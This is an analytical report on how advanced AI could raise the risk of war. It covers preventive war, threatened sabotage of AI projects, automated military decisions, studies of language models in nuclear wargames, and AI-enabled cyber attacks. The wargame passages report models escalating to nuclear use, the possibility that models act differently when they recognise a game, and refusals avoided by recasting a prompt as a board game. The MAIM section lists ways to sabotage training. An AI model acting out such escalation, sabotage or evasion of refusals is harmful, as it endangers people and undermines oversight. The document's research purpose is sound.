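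The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon is more careful about 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the Germans also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, but probably didn't cause the war by itself.

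Leaders have also considered preventive attacks and decided against them. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This is a reason to doubt that fear of a rival's breakthrough usually leads to war.

A rising state can reduce the danger by limiting its own gains. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was often expected to let others gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack. An AI leader could share access to its models or accept a limit on its compute. However, compute is a source of power, like strategically important land. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly for fear that he would use them to press for more. Powell's analysis suggests that concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance of power only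 slightly. Two states that wanted to even out their compute would therefore be safer doing it in stages.

Powell also describes how war can start without a sudden shift in power. A state may fight because deterring its rival year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat once. An AI race that took up a growing share of two countries' budgets could create this motive even if neither pulled ahead.

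### Would advanced AI bring a sudden shift?

Whether AI resembles the sudden or the gradual case depends on how its capabilities grow. The OpenAI team that wrote on international security considers two nations, one ahead in AI and the other permanently behind. The leader can keep racing or agree to maintain rough parity. The follower can try to cripple the leader's AI or wait. If AI improves gradually as developers add resources, the follower loses by attacking and can tolerate the results of waiting. If AI improves suddenly and soon brings a decisive advantage, the follower has a stronger reason to attack. In both cases the leader wants to keep its lead, because AI is useful for much more than defence.

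This scenario leaves out bargaining, so it doesn't explain why the leader can't offer the follower concessions in return for waiting. The commitment problem explains why. The leader would have to make most of the concessions after it no longer needed to, so the follower can't rely on its promise to make them.

The team also describes an intermediate case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. A narrow skill could still shift power suddenly if it threatened something a rival can't do without. For example, a system that could reliably disable a country's nuclear communications would alarm that country's government even if it were mediocre at everything else. Superhuman skill at mathematics would probably take longer to affect the balance of power, leaving rivals time to respond.

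In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation that advises the US government, set out conditions that make a preventive attack more or less tempting. They consider states that might fight to deny a rival the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what other writers call advanced AI) and states that might fight to secure those advantages for themselves. An attack could therefore come from the country that is behind, or from a leading country that expects its rival to catch up and wants to act while it is still ahead.

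In the later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the odds of an attack depend on what leaders believe about AGI. According to the newsletter Import AI's summary of the paper, the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

In the two-period model, whether the declining state attacks depends on how likely it thinks its rival's breakthrough is. Its chance of winning a war is 50%, but would fall to 20% after a breakthrough. If war costs 0.1, the state attacks only if it thinks the breakthrough is more than about 42% likely. It therefore waits if its estimate is 30% and attacks if its estimate is 60%, even though the rival and its technology are the same in both cases.

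According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary reposted under a Spanish title, uncertainty could make the pressure to act especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure. Leaders who think a breakthrough is unlikely may become more afraid after a single intelligence report. The OpenAI team worries that today's uncertainty has produced a "false stability", in which governments put off costly preparations because nobody can tell whether they are necessary.

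Researchers disagree about how large the danger is. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the race for superintelligence and argues that they create a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mostly because of the commitment problem. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed of the race itself. It also includes differing views on whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available.

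### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a state that fears a rival's breakthrough to threaten the rival's AI project rather than go to war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI developers.

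Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They will do so because everyone would be in danger if the state lost control of the system, and the rivals would be at its mercy if it kept control. Every state can foresee this response, so none should make an open bid for dominance. The researchers think this situation already exists and needs no treaty, as long as governments recognise it.

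Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. Spies would first find out what the rival is building. Insiders could then tamper with training data or a model's parameters, and hackers could quietly degrade the training so that the finished model performs poorly. The paper cites Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. If secret methods failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, and threats against other targets last. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

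Sabotage can look attractive even when full-scale war doesn't. In the nuclear version of the model, suppose the declining state can stop the breakthrough at a loss of 0.2 and keep an even share of the total prize. That is worth 2.3, compared with 1 for waiting. But sabotage might lead to war, which would mean a loss of 3. If the chance of war is one in ten, the expected value of sabotage falls to 2.0, still better than waiting. If the chance is one in two, it falls to 0.8, which is worse than waiting. A threat of sabotage is therefore believable only if the state making it thinks it can avoid a large war.

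MAIM can last only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they will, because even a rich state would struggle to protect a huge data centre. Building it underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling it and adding many more chips later would be difficult. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They also recommend that states agree not to build such fortifications, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

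### Can the threat work?

Red lines are much less clear for AI than for nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but the same data centre can train both a customer-service model and a system meant to dominate rivals. A state therefore risks attacking a harmless commercial project if it acts early, or acting too late if it waits for proof.

Hendrycks and colleagues see setting thresholds as a continuing problem with no purely technical solution. They want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to particular actions. They also identify an especially dangerous activity, "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely without people. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Intelligence recursion is a more specific thing for governments to forbid than "dangerous AI", but companies already use AI in their research,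 and an outsider would find it hard to tell when people had stopped contributing anything important.

A hidden or dispersed project is also difficult to sabotage. The paper's reply is convincing for a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, because satellites could see the site and its large staff would give spies many opportunities. It is less convincing if developers spread training over many ordinary data centres, or if the breakthrough is an idea that needs little compute. Sabotage also has to happen before training ends. After that, a state can copy the finished model to other sites, so destroying the original data centre no longer removes it.

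Better security could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI-driven surveillance might stop covert sabotage and that developers might learn to resist cyberattacks. Deterrence would then depend on threatening missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. A government can deny or ignore an unexplained failure in a training run, but not a missile strike on its territory.

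Besides the agreed ladder of responses, Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing the danger of escalation by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making them more transparent, so that rivals have less reason to suspect the worst. These measures would help, but they don't remove a conflict between secrecy and deterrence. Sabotage that goes unnoticed is less likely to provoke retaliation, but it also can't deter anyone. Once governments expect sabotage, they may also mistake an ordinary technical failure for an attack.

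A deeper weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that MAIM requires a state to act before its rival's breakthrough, on uncertain evidence about how close the rival is. A state with secure nuclear forces can wait until it has been attacked and then retaliate. Having to act early creates the same pressure that leads to preventive war. Sabotage may be less damaging than war, but leaders still have to decide under that pressure.

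Other strategies try to reduce the pressure to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a direct reply to MAIM, would replace threats of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. RAND's AGI Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled forces. In the model, good countermeasures would raise the declining state's later chance of winning from 20% towards 45%, which would make waiting attractive again.

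AGI Rideout and MAIM conflict over how well states should protect data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider strong protection destabilising because a state whose data centres are hard to sabotage could safely try for dominance. RAND argues that resilience discourages attacks by making them less useful. Which view is right depends on how quickly the protected state gains power after attacks fail. Resilience keeps the peace if the gains are gradual, but if they are sudden, rivals may fear the state more because they have lost their easiest way of stopping it.

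### Do leaders think a breakthrough is near?

Some official statements suggest that American policymakers take the possibility of a decisive AI breakthrough seriously. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such systems. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI. But according to the plan, the benefits will go to the country with the largest AI ecosystem, and a government can want to have the largest ecosystem without expecting a sudden breakthrough.

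China's "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, puts even more weight on adoption. It aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. This is consistent with Chinese leaders expecting AI to bring power through wide use over many years, but the plan is weak evidence of what they believe in private.

The two governments' actions on chips are probably better evidence than their statements. Washington has approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and Beijing has kept many of those chips out of the mainland. Washington would be unlikely to sell powerful chips to a rival it expected to make a decisive breakthrough within two or three years, and Beijing would be unlikely to refuse them if it hoped to win such a race. But Washington still bars sales of Nvidia's newest chips, so it does think a lead is worth protecting.

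The former officials and other experts the OpenAI team interviewed for its February 2026 paper did not describe a settled belief either. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, called the problem "massive uncertainty". Another said officials have enough information but lack a "visceral" belief in it. None of them could speak for China's leaders.

Scholars disagree about whether leaders should believe a breakthrough is imminent. Erskine and Miller (2026) say in *Computer says, “war”* that there is no basis for claims that AGI has arrived or is about to arrive. Even if they are right, preventive war remains a danger, because a government could attack to stop a breakthrough it wrongly believes is coming.

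On this evidence, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be acting as if a decisive breakthrough were close. This judgement is tentative because governments have reasons to hide what they think. A state close to a breakthrough would want to avoid alarming its rivals, and one planning to sabotage a rival's project would not announce it.

Beliefs could also change faster than the technology. Import AI points out that government advisers who persuade leaders that powerful AI is coming may help them prepare, but may also give them a reason to attack. Keeping leaders uninformed would be a poor solution, since they might then learn of a rival's progress during a crisis, with little time to check whether it was real.

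## How AI in military decisions can speed up and widen a war

The way armed forces use AI could also draw two governments into a war that neither planned. Commanders may have less time to think, and the officers who approve attacks may stop checking them properly. Automated forces on the two sides may react to each other before anyone can step in. Leaders may find it easier to start fighting if they can send machines instead of soldiers. None of this requires the kind of breakthrough that might provoke a preventive war, and armies already use some of the technology.

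### Less time to decide

AI can give leaders more time to decide, as well as less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. A president's staff need 12 minutes to confirm the launch and explain the options, and an order to retaliate takes 8 minutes to reach the forces, so the president has 10 minutes to think. If AI cuts the staff's work to 4 minutes, the president has 18. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is a legitimate case for using AI in nuclear warning systems, because it could make warnings more reliable and give leaders more time.

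The time AI saves is lost if the enemy's missiles become faster too. If they arrive in 15 minutes, the president has only 3 minutes to decide, even with AI. A large first strike could also destroy a country's missiles in their silos, which gives its leaders a reason to launch as soon as they receive a warning.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars detected no missiles. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning, although he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have discounted its own data in this way.

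His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that today's language models can consider context and might also notice that an attack with only five missiles makes little sense. They probably would in this case, but Petrov's story is famous and almost certainly in their training data, so a correct answer is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind of false alarm.

In conventional war, competition pushes armies to act faster. A commander who waits for a person to check each target may lose to one who doesn't, even if the faster side makes more mistakes. Scharre thinks armies can still choose how they automate. He notes that senior American officers often say they want a human "in the loop", though this isn't official US policy.

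### When approval becomes a formality

Human oversight of a military AI is a safeguard only if the person overseeing it has the time and information to disagree. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn that officials may rely on an AI adviser so heavily that they carry out its proposals with little thought. The AI would then be making the decisions, even if the rules assigned them to humans.

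Officers have reason to rely on an AI system that is right nine times out of ten, because carefully checking its recommendations will usually waste time. Their superiors notice the delays but may never learn of the mistakes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot crews were supervising the system but had little time to overrule it.

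The most detailed allegations of routine approval of AI-selected targets concern Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If these numbers are right, up to about 3,700 people were marked by mistake. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records.

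### Flash wars

Scharre compares the danger of automated forces reacting to each other to a "flash crash" on a stock exchange. On 6 May 2010, an American investor used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to share prices. According to the regulators' report, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was soon down almost 1,000 points on the day. Then the Chicago exchange's software halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, prices steadied, and the market recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Economists still disagree about how much that one program contributed to the crash.

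A "flash war" would start in a similar way. Two fleets of drones might face each other at a disputed border, each with orders to send up two drones for every one it detects approaching. If one side sent a single drone on patrol, the other would answer with two, the first would answer with four, and the tenth response would be 1,024 drones. If each response took ten seconds, this would take under two minutes. Both sets of orders might have looked cautious to the officers who wrote them, since neither fleet would act until it detected the other side approaching.

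The comparison with markets understates the danger in one respect. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel bad trades afterwards, as American exchanges did in 2010. Scharre points out that nobody can call a timeout in a war. Two rivals could agree in advance to hold back their automated forces in a crisis, but each would have to trust the other to do it.

In other respects, the comparison with automated trading exaggerates the danger. Share prices can move in milliseconds, but drones take time to reach their targets, and a force with 300 drones can't launch 1,024. Missile defence and cyber operations come closer to the speed of trading. Scharre himself thinks that large-scale war too fast for people to control might be several decades away. Militaries can also let machines shoot down incoming missiles, as warships have been able to do since the 1980s, while people decide whether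 to attack the country that launched them.

This last decision is the hardest to automate. In a standoff such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, a government may tell its officers to defend themselves but not start a war. Scharre notes that this order is ambiguous but that people can follow it by using their judgement. A programmer would have to specify in advance what counts as self-defence.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

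In interviews with the OpenAI team, former officials warned that AI could make "riskless warfare" seem normal. Fearon's bargaining model shows why this could make peace harder to keep. If two equally strong states would each lose 0.2 by fighting over a prize worth 1, both prefer any deal that gives state A between 0.3 and 0.7. If robots reduce A's loss to 0.05, A will refuse anything below 0.45. Both sides would still prefer some deals to war, but B may not realise how much A's demands have risen. If B offers 0.35, which A would have accepted before, A will fight.

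Unmanned systems can also make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have found it much harder to hold back if a crew had died.

Cheap machines may prolong a war. Scharre expects that people will still have to suffer and die before governments agree to stop fighting. If he is right, armies that run short of drones will go on fighting with soldiers, or attack cities to make the other side give in. Both armies in Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones, and the war has still killed and wounded a great many soldiers.

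### Language models in wargames

Researchers have tested how AI advisers might behave in a crisis by having language models play wargames. Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed an invented country for 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. The copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Some games started peacefully, while others began just after an invasion or a cyberattack.

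The researchers scored the actions by severity. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and they tended to start arms races even in the peaceful scenario. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

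Kenneth Payne of King's College London used more capable models and a longer contest in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only written descriptions.

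In 95% of the games, at least one model reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets in the disputed area. This figure may overstate actual use, because Payne ranked threats of a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland above tactical strikes. At least one model made such a threat in 76% of the games. In 268 cases where a model made a nuclear move, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing.

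GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Twelve games are too few to measure the effect precisely, and Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the stories differed as well as the time limits. Still, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every game with a deadline, and an evaluation without deadlines would have made it look much safer.

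All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises this rule and argues that the game rewarded aggression. According to the post, the models' own choices stopped short of nuclear attacks on cities in more than 95% of games.

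The complaint that the game rewarded escalation is fair, because the side that escalated further each turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The objection about the accident rule is weaker, because in one of the two games GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes before the rule made things worse.

### Why the results differ so much

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave the models more freedom than Payne did. In the game they describe in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), a border crisis between two nuclear powers, the models set their own goals and wrote their own moves. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League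 and Dawson changed both features of Payne's study at once, so theirs was not a replication, and they can't tell whether the goals or the freedom to write moves made the difference. They also ran each version only a few times.

Two larger experiments asked the models single questions. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could win immediately by destroying an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. The prompt said that the leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios with real countries in the leading role. They gave eight models thousands of variations of these scenarios and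 collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, or they could threaten or use force, either conventional or nuclear.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the games while keeping the model the same.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Long crisis without a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher in 17% of its games |
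| Payne | Crisis with a deadline | Reached tactical nuclear use or higher in all of its games |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless enemy | Launched in 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five options | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers |

The results differ too much for differences in the measures to be the only explanation. A model that almost never recommends nuclear use in one test almost always launches in another. The rules, the goals and the wording of the task therefore matter at least as much as any fixed tendency in the model.

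Small changes to a prompt can greatly change how often a model launches. When the launch was unnecessary for victory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the rate from 40% to 93%; with an instruction to reason in Japanese, it was 37%. Five of the nine models, though, launched in most runs regardless of the language.

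Asking the same question again can also change the answer. Jensen and colleagues put each prompt to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The models threatened nuclear force in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model, and used it much less often. On average they chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. That difference may partly reflect the countries' real policies. Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military, took part in the study, but the finding that models are unreliable is unlikely to help its sales.

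One of several theories about why models escalate, from Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), is that they learn to do so from their training texts. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, and records of these rarely reach the training data. The theory is plausible, but it doesn't explain why League and Dawson's models stayed peaceful until they received a new goal.

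Other research is less alarming. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but diverged in later rounds. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, however, found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

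None of these games reproduces how a government would use an AI adviser. A real system would have its own instructions and access to intelligence reports, and officials could question its advice, ignore it or ask for options that a fixed menu leaves out. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed answers, the models did so in 19% of crisis responses, often to combine options or attach conditions. Developers have since replaced many of the models tested. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a game, so neither restraint nor aggression in a simulation settles how it would act in a real crisis.

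The disagreement between runs may be the most important result for a government that wants to use such advice. An official who asks once may get a recommendation to threaten nuclear war and never learn that asking again would have produced a different recommendation.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by weakening second-strike capability. Missile submarines are safe because they are hard to find. AI could help a rival detect faint traces of them by combining data from underwater microphones, magnetic sensors and satellites. On land, it could search millions of satellite images for the trucks that carry mobile missiles.

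The United States plans to build 12 Columbia-class missile submarines. In the OpenAI team's example, detection research speeds up tenfold from 2030. Before the last of these submarines made its first patrol, the science would already be 50 years beyond the level planners would have expected by the time that submarine retired.

Sceptics reply that AI can separate a weak signal from noise but can't recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. Light and most radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and the ocean is noisy. A steel hull also disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range of a magnetic detector requires eight times the sensitivity.

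A truck carrying a mobile missile at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres in half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. The attacker would have to search about 1,250 square kilometres to find the truck again, or follow it without a break. Clouds, tunnels and decoys make this harder. Defenders can also use AI, for example to plan routes that avoid satellites or to design decoys that fool the attacker's software.

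An attacker also has to find every target at once. If a country has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of finding all four is about 66% (0.9 to the fourth power). Even at 99% for each, there is about a 4% chance that at least one escapes. These figures assume that the searches succeed or fail independently, but a new sensor that works against one kind of submarine might reveal every submarine of that kind. A country that keeps only one submarine at sea also has much less protection.

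Fear of such a sensor could cause trouble before anyone builds one. A government can't inspect a rival's secret detection network, and the rival can't easily prove that the network doesn't work. The government may respond by spreading out its forces or planning to launch at the first warning. Its leaders would then have as little time as Petrov did to decide whether an alarm was real.

### What armies have used so far

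Armed forces confirm some uses of AI, but many of the most striking accounts come from unnamed officers or from companies promoting their products. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", was helping it produce targets quickly in Gaza. Accounts conflict on how carefully officers checked those targets, as they do for Lavender, another Israeli system.

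The United States has also confirmed that it uses AI to find targets. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses drone and satellite images, had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. She said people checked the software's suggestions. The command had also tried software that proposed attack plans, but this software often did worse than people.

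Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, but most are not autonomous weapons. Scharre describes tens of thousands at the front, mostly under remote control and not working together as a swarm. If jamming cuts the radio link, some can keep following a target that a pilot has already chosen. Companies have claimed that their drones can also find and choose targets themselves, but this is hard to verify because a wreck or a video rarely shows whether a person picked the target.

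The public knows least about language models in military planning. Rivera and colleagues cite a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five such models in a simulated conflict. A US Air Force colonel involved in the tests said that the military could deploy them "in the very near term". The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but did not make clear what the model had done. A model that summarised documents for the raid would pose very different risks from one that recommended when to attack.

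### Could AI prevent mistakes?

AI could prevent some of the mistakes that people already make in war. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own system showed the aircraft climbing. Software that pointed out the contradiction might have saved the passengers. AI could also warn a pilot that civilians have entered a target area, or compare a target with a list of hospitals and schools. A drone that can still steer after being jammed may be less likely to crash into the wrong building.

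Better information could also prevent some wars by correcting the overconfidence that Fearon describes or exposing a false alarm in a nuclear warning system.

These benefits are possible, but they depend on what commanders do with the time and accuracy they gain. Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a week and hits the wrong target in 10 of them. If AI halves the error rate but lets the air force make 400 strikes a week, it will hit the wrong target 20 times. If the air force instead kept to 100 strikes and used the saved time to check each one, it would make five or fewer mistakes.

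Commanders also decide how many civilian deaths to accept even when their information about a target is correct. The officers who spoke to +972 said that early in the war the army had allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. The Israeli military rejected the allegations and said it assessed each strike individually. If the officers' account is accurate, a perfect identification system would not have prevented those deaths.

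There is too little evidence from recent wars to show whether AI has reduced civilian harm overall. A high death toll in a war with AI targeting may have other causes, and software that makes few errors in a demonstration may make more against an enemy who hides and jams signals. Investigators would need to compare similar strikes with and without AI, and count the strikes that commanders ordered only because the software had found the target. Armies hold most of those records and rarely publish them.

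## How AI makes cyber operations cheaper and more numerous

Outsiders can learn more about AI in cyber operations than about AI in military targeting, because security companies and AI developers publish accounts of attacks they discover. A cyber operation is an attempt to get into someone else's computers to spy, steal, extort money or cause damage. States and criminals have run such operations for decades, but only as many as their skilled people had time for. AI can now do a growing share of that work.

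### Where skilled labour set the limit

In most operations, the intruders first choose a target and study it. They get in, often with a stolen password or through a software flaw, and then move from the first computer to more valuable ones. Finally, they copy, lock or destroy what they came for. Spies who want to stay for months must also avoid notice.

Crude mass attacks were cheap long before language models, but attacks that required someone to think hard about a particular victim or program took expensive labour. For example, an expert might need weeks to find a *zero-day*, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and to write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it. Intruders in an unfamiliar network had to work out which computers mattered, and afterwards somebody had to read the stolen files to find the valuable ones.

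According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a shortage of working exploits and of people skilled enough to use them has historically limited cyber operations. In *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the American think tank CNAS, Caleb Withers points out that armed forces also have to plan and coordinate these operations well in advance, which can stop them from achieving what they want in a war. He thinks sufficiently capable AI could remove this delay.

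### What changes when an attempt costs $10

An attack is worth attempting if the chance of success multiplied by the gain is greater than the cost. If a target would bring a criminal $5,000 and the chance of success is 1%, an attempt is worth $50 on average. On average, the criminal loses $9,950 if the attempt takes a specialist's time and costs $10,000, but makes $40 if software does the work for $10.

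Lower costs also change who is worth attacking. If an attack costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of success, criminals can expect to profit only from victims who would yield more than $1 million. If it costs $10, the threshold falls to $1,000. The table applies this to an invented economy with three kinds of target.

| Target | Number | Gain from a success | Value of an attempt | Pays at $10,000? | Pays at $10? |
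|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | $2 million | $20,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | 10,000 | $50,000 | $500 | No | Yes |
| Small | 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $50 | No | Yes |

At the higher cost, criminals attack only the 100 large organisations and can expect one success, worth $2 million. At the lower cost, they attack everyone and can expect about 10,100 successes, worth $57 million, of which small victims lose $50 million. A village clinic that was not worth attacking before is now a target, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

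The example leaves out the work that follows a break-in, such as negotiating the ransom or selling the data, and then laundering the money. If this work costs $4,500 per success, a small target yields only $500. With a 1% chance of success, an attempt is then worth $5, so criminals will leave the target alone even if an attempt costs only $10. Defenders can get the same result by cutting the chance of success to 0.1%. Simple precautions that would barely delay a determined spy can therefore make mass attacks unprofitable.

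In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared what models cost on test tasks that they always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On another set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A real attack would cost more, because it combines many such tasks and the attacker also pays for failures and for ways to hide. Still, the figures show that AI labour costs very little for some work that used to need a trained person.

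### How quickly the models are improving

AISI measures progress by the length of task a model can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Two years of growth from 16 minutes would bring it to about two hours at the slower rate and about nine hours at the faster one.

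Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not measure how much better, because both solved nearly all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, and AISI estimated many of the human times instead of measuring them. It also limited how much text each model could process per task, which made the models comparable but understated what they could do. The exact doubling time is therefore uncertain, but the trend is clearly upward. Results for general software work from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar rate, a doubling every 4.2 months.

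To test whether a model can carry out a whole operation rather than just single tasks, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in which a full takeover requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six.

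Ten attempts are too few to rank a model that finished three times against one that finished six, but the change from none to several is harder to attribute to chance. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which involves industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed because it got stuck in the office part of the network. More computing power also helped. The models were still making progress when they reached AISI's spending limit, so an attacker with a larger budget could expect better results from the same model.

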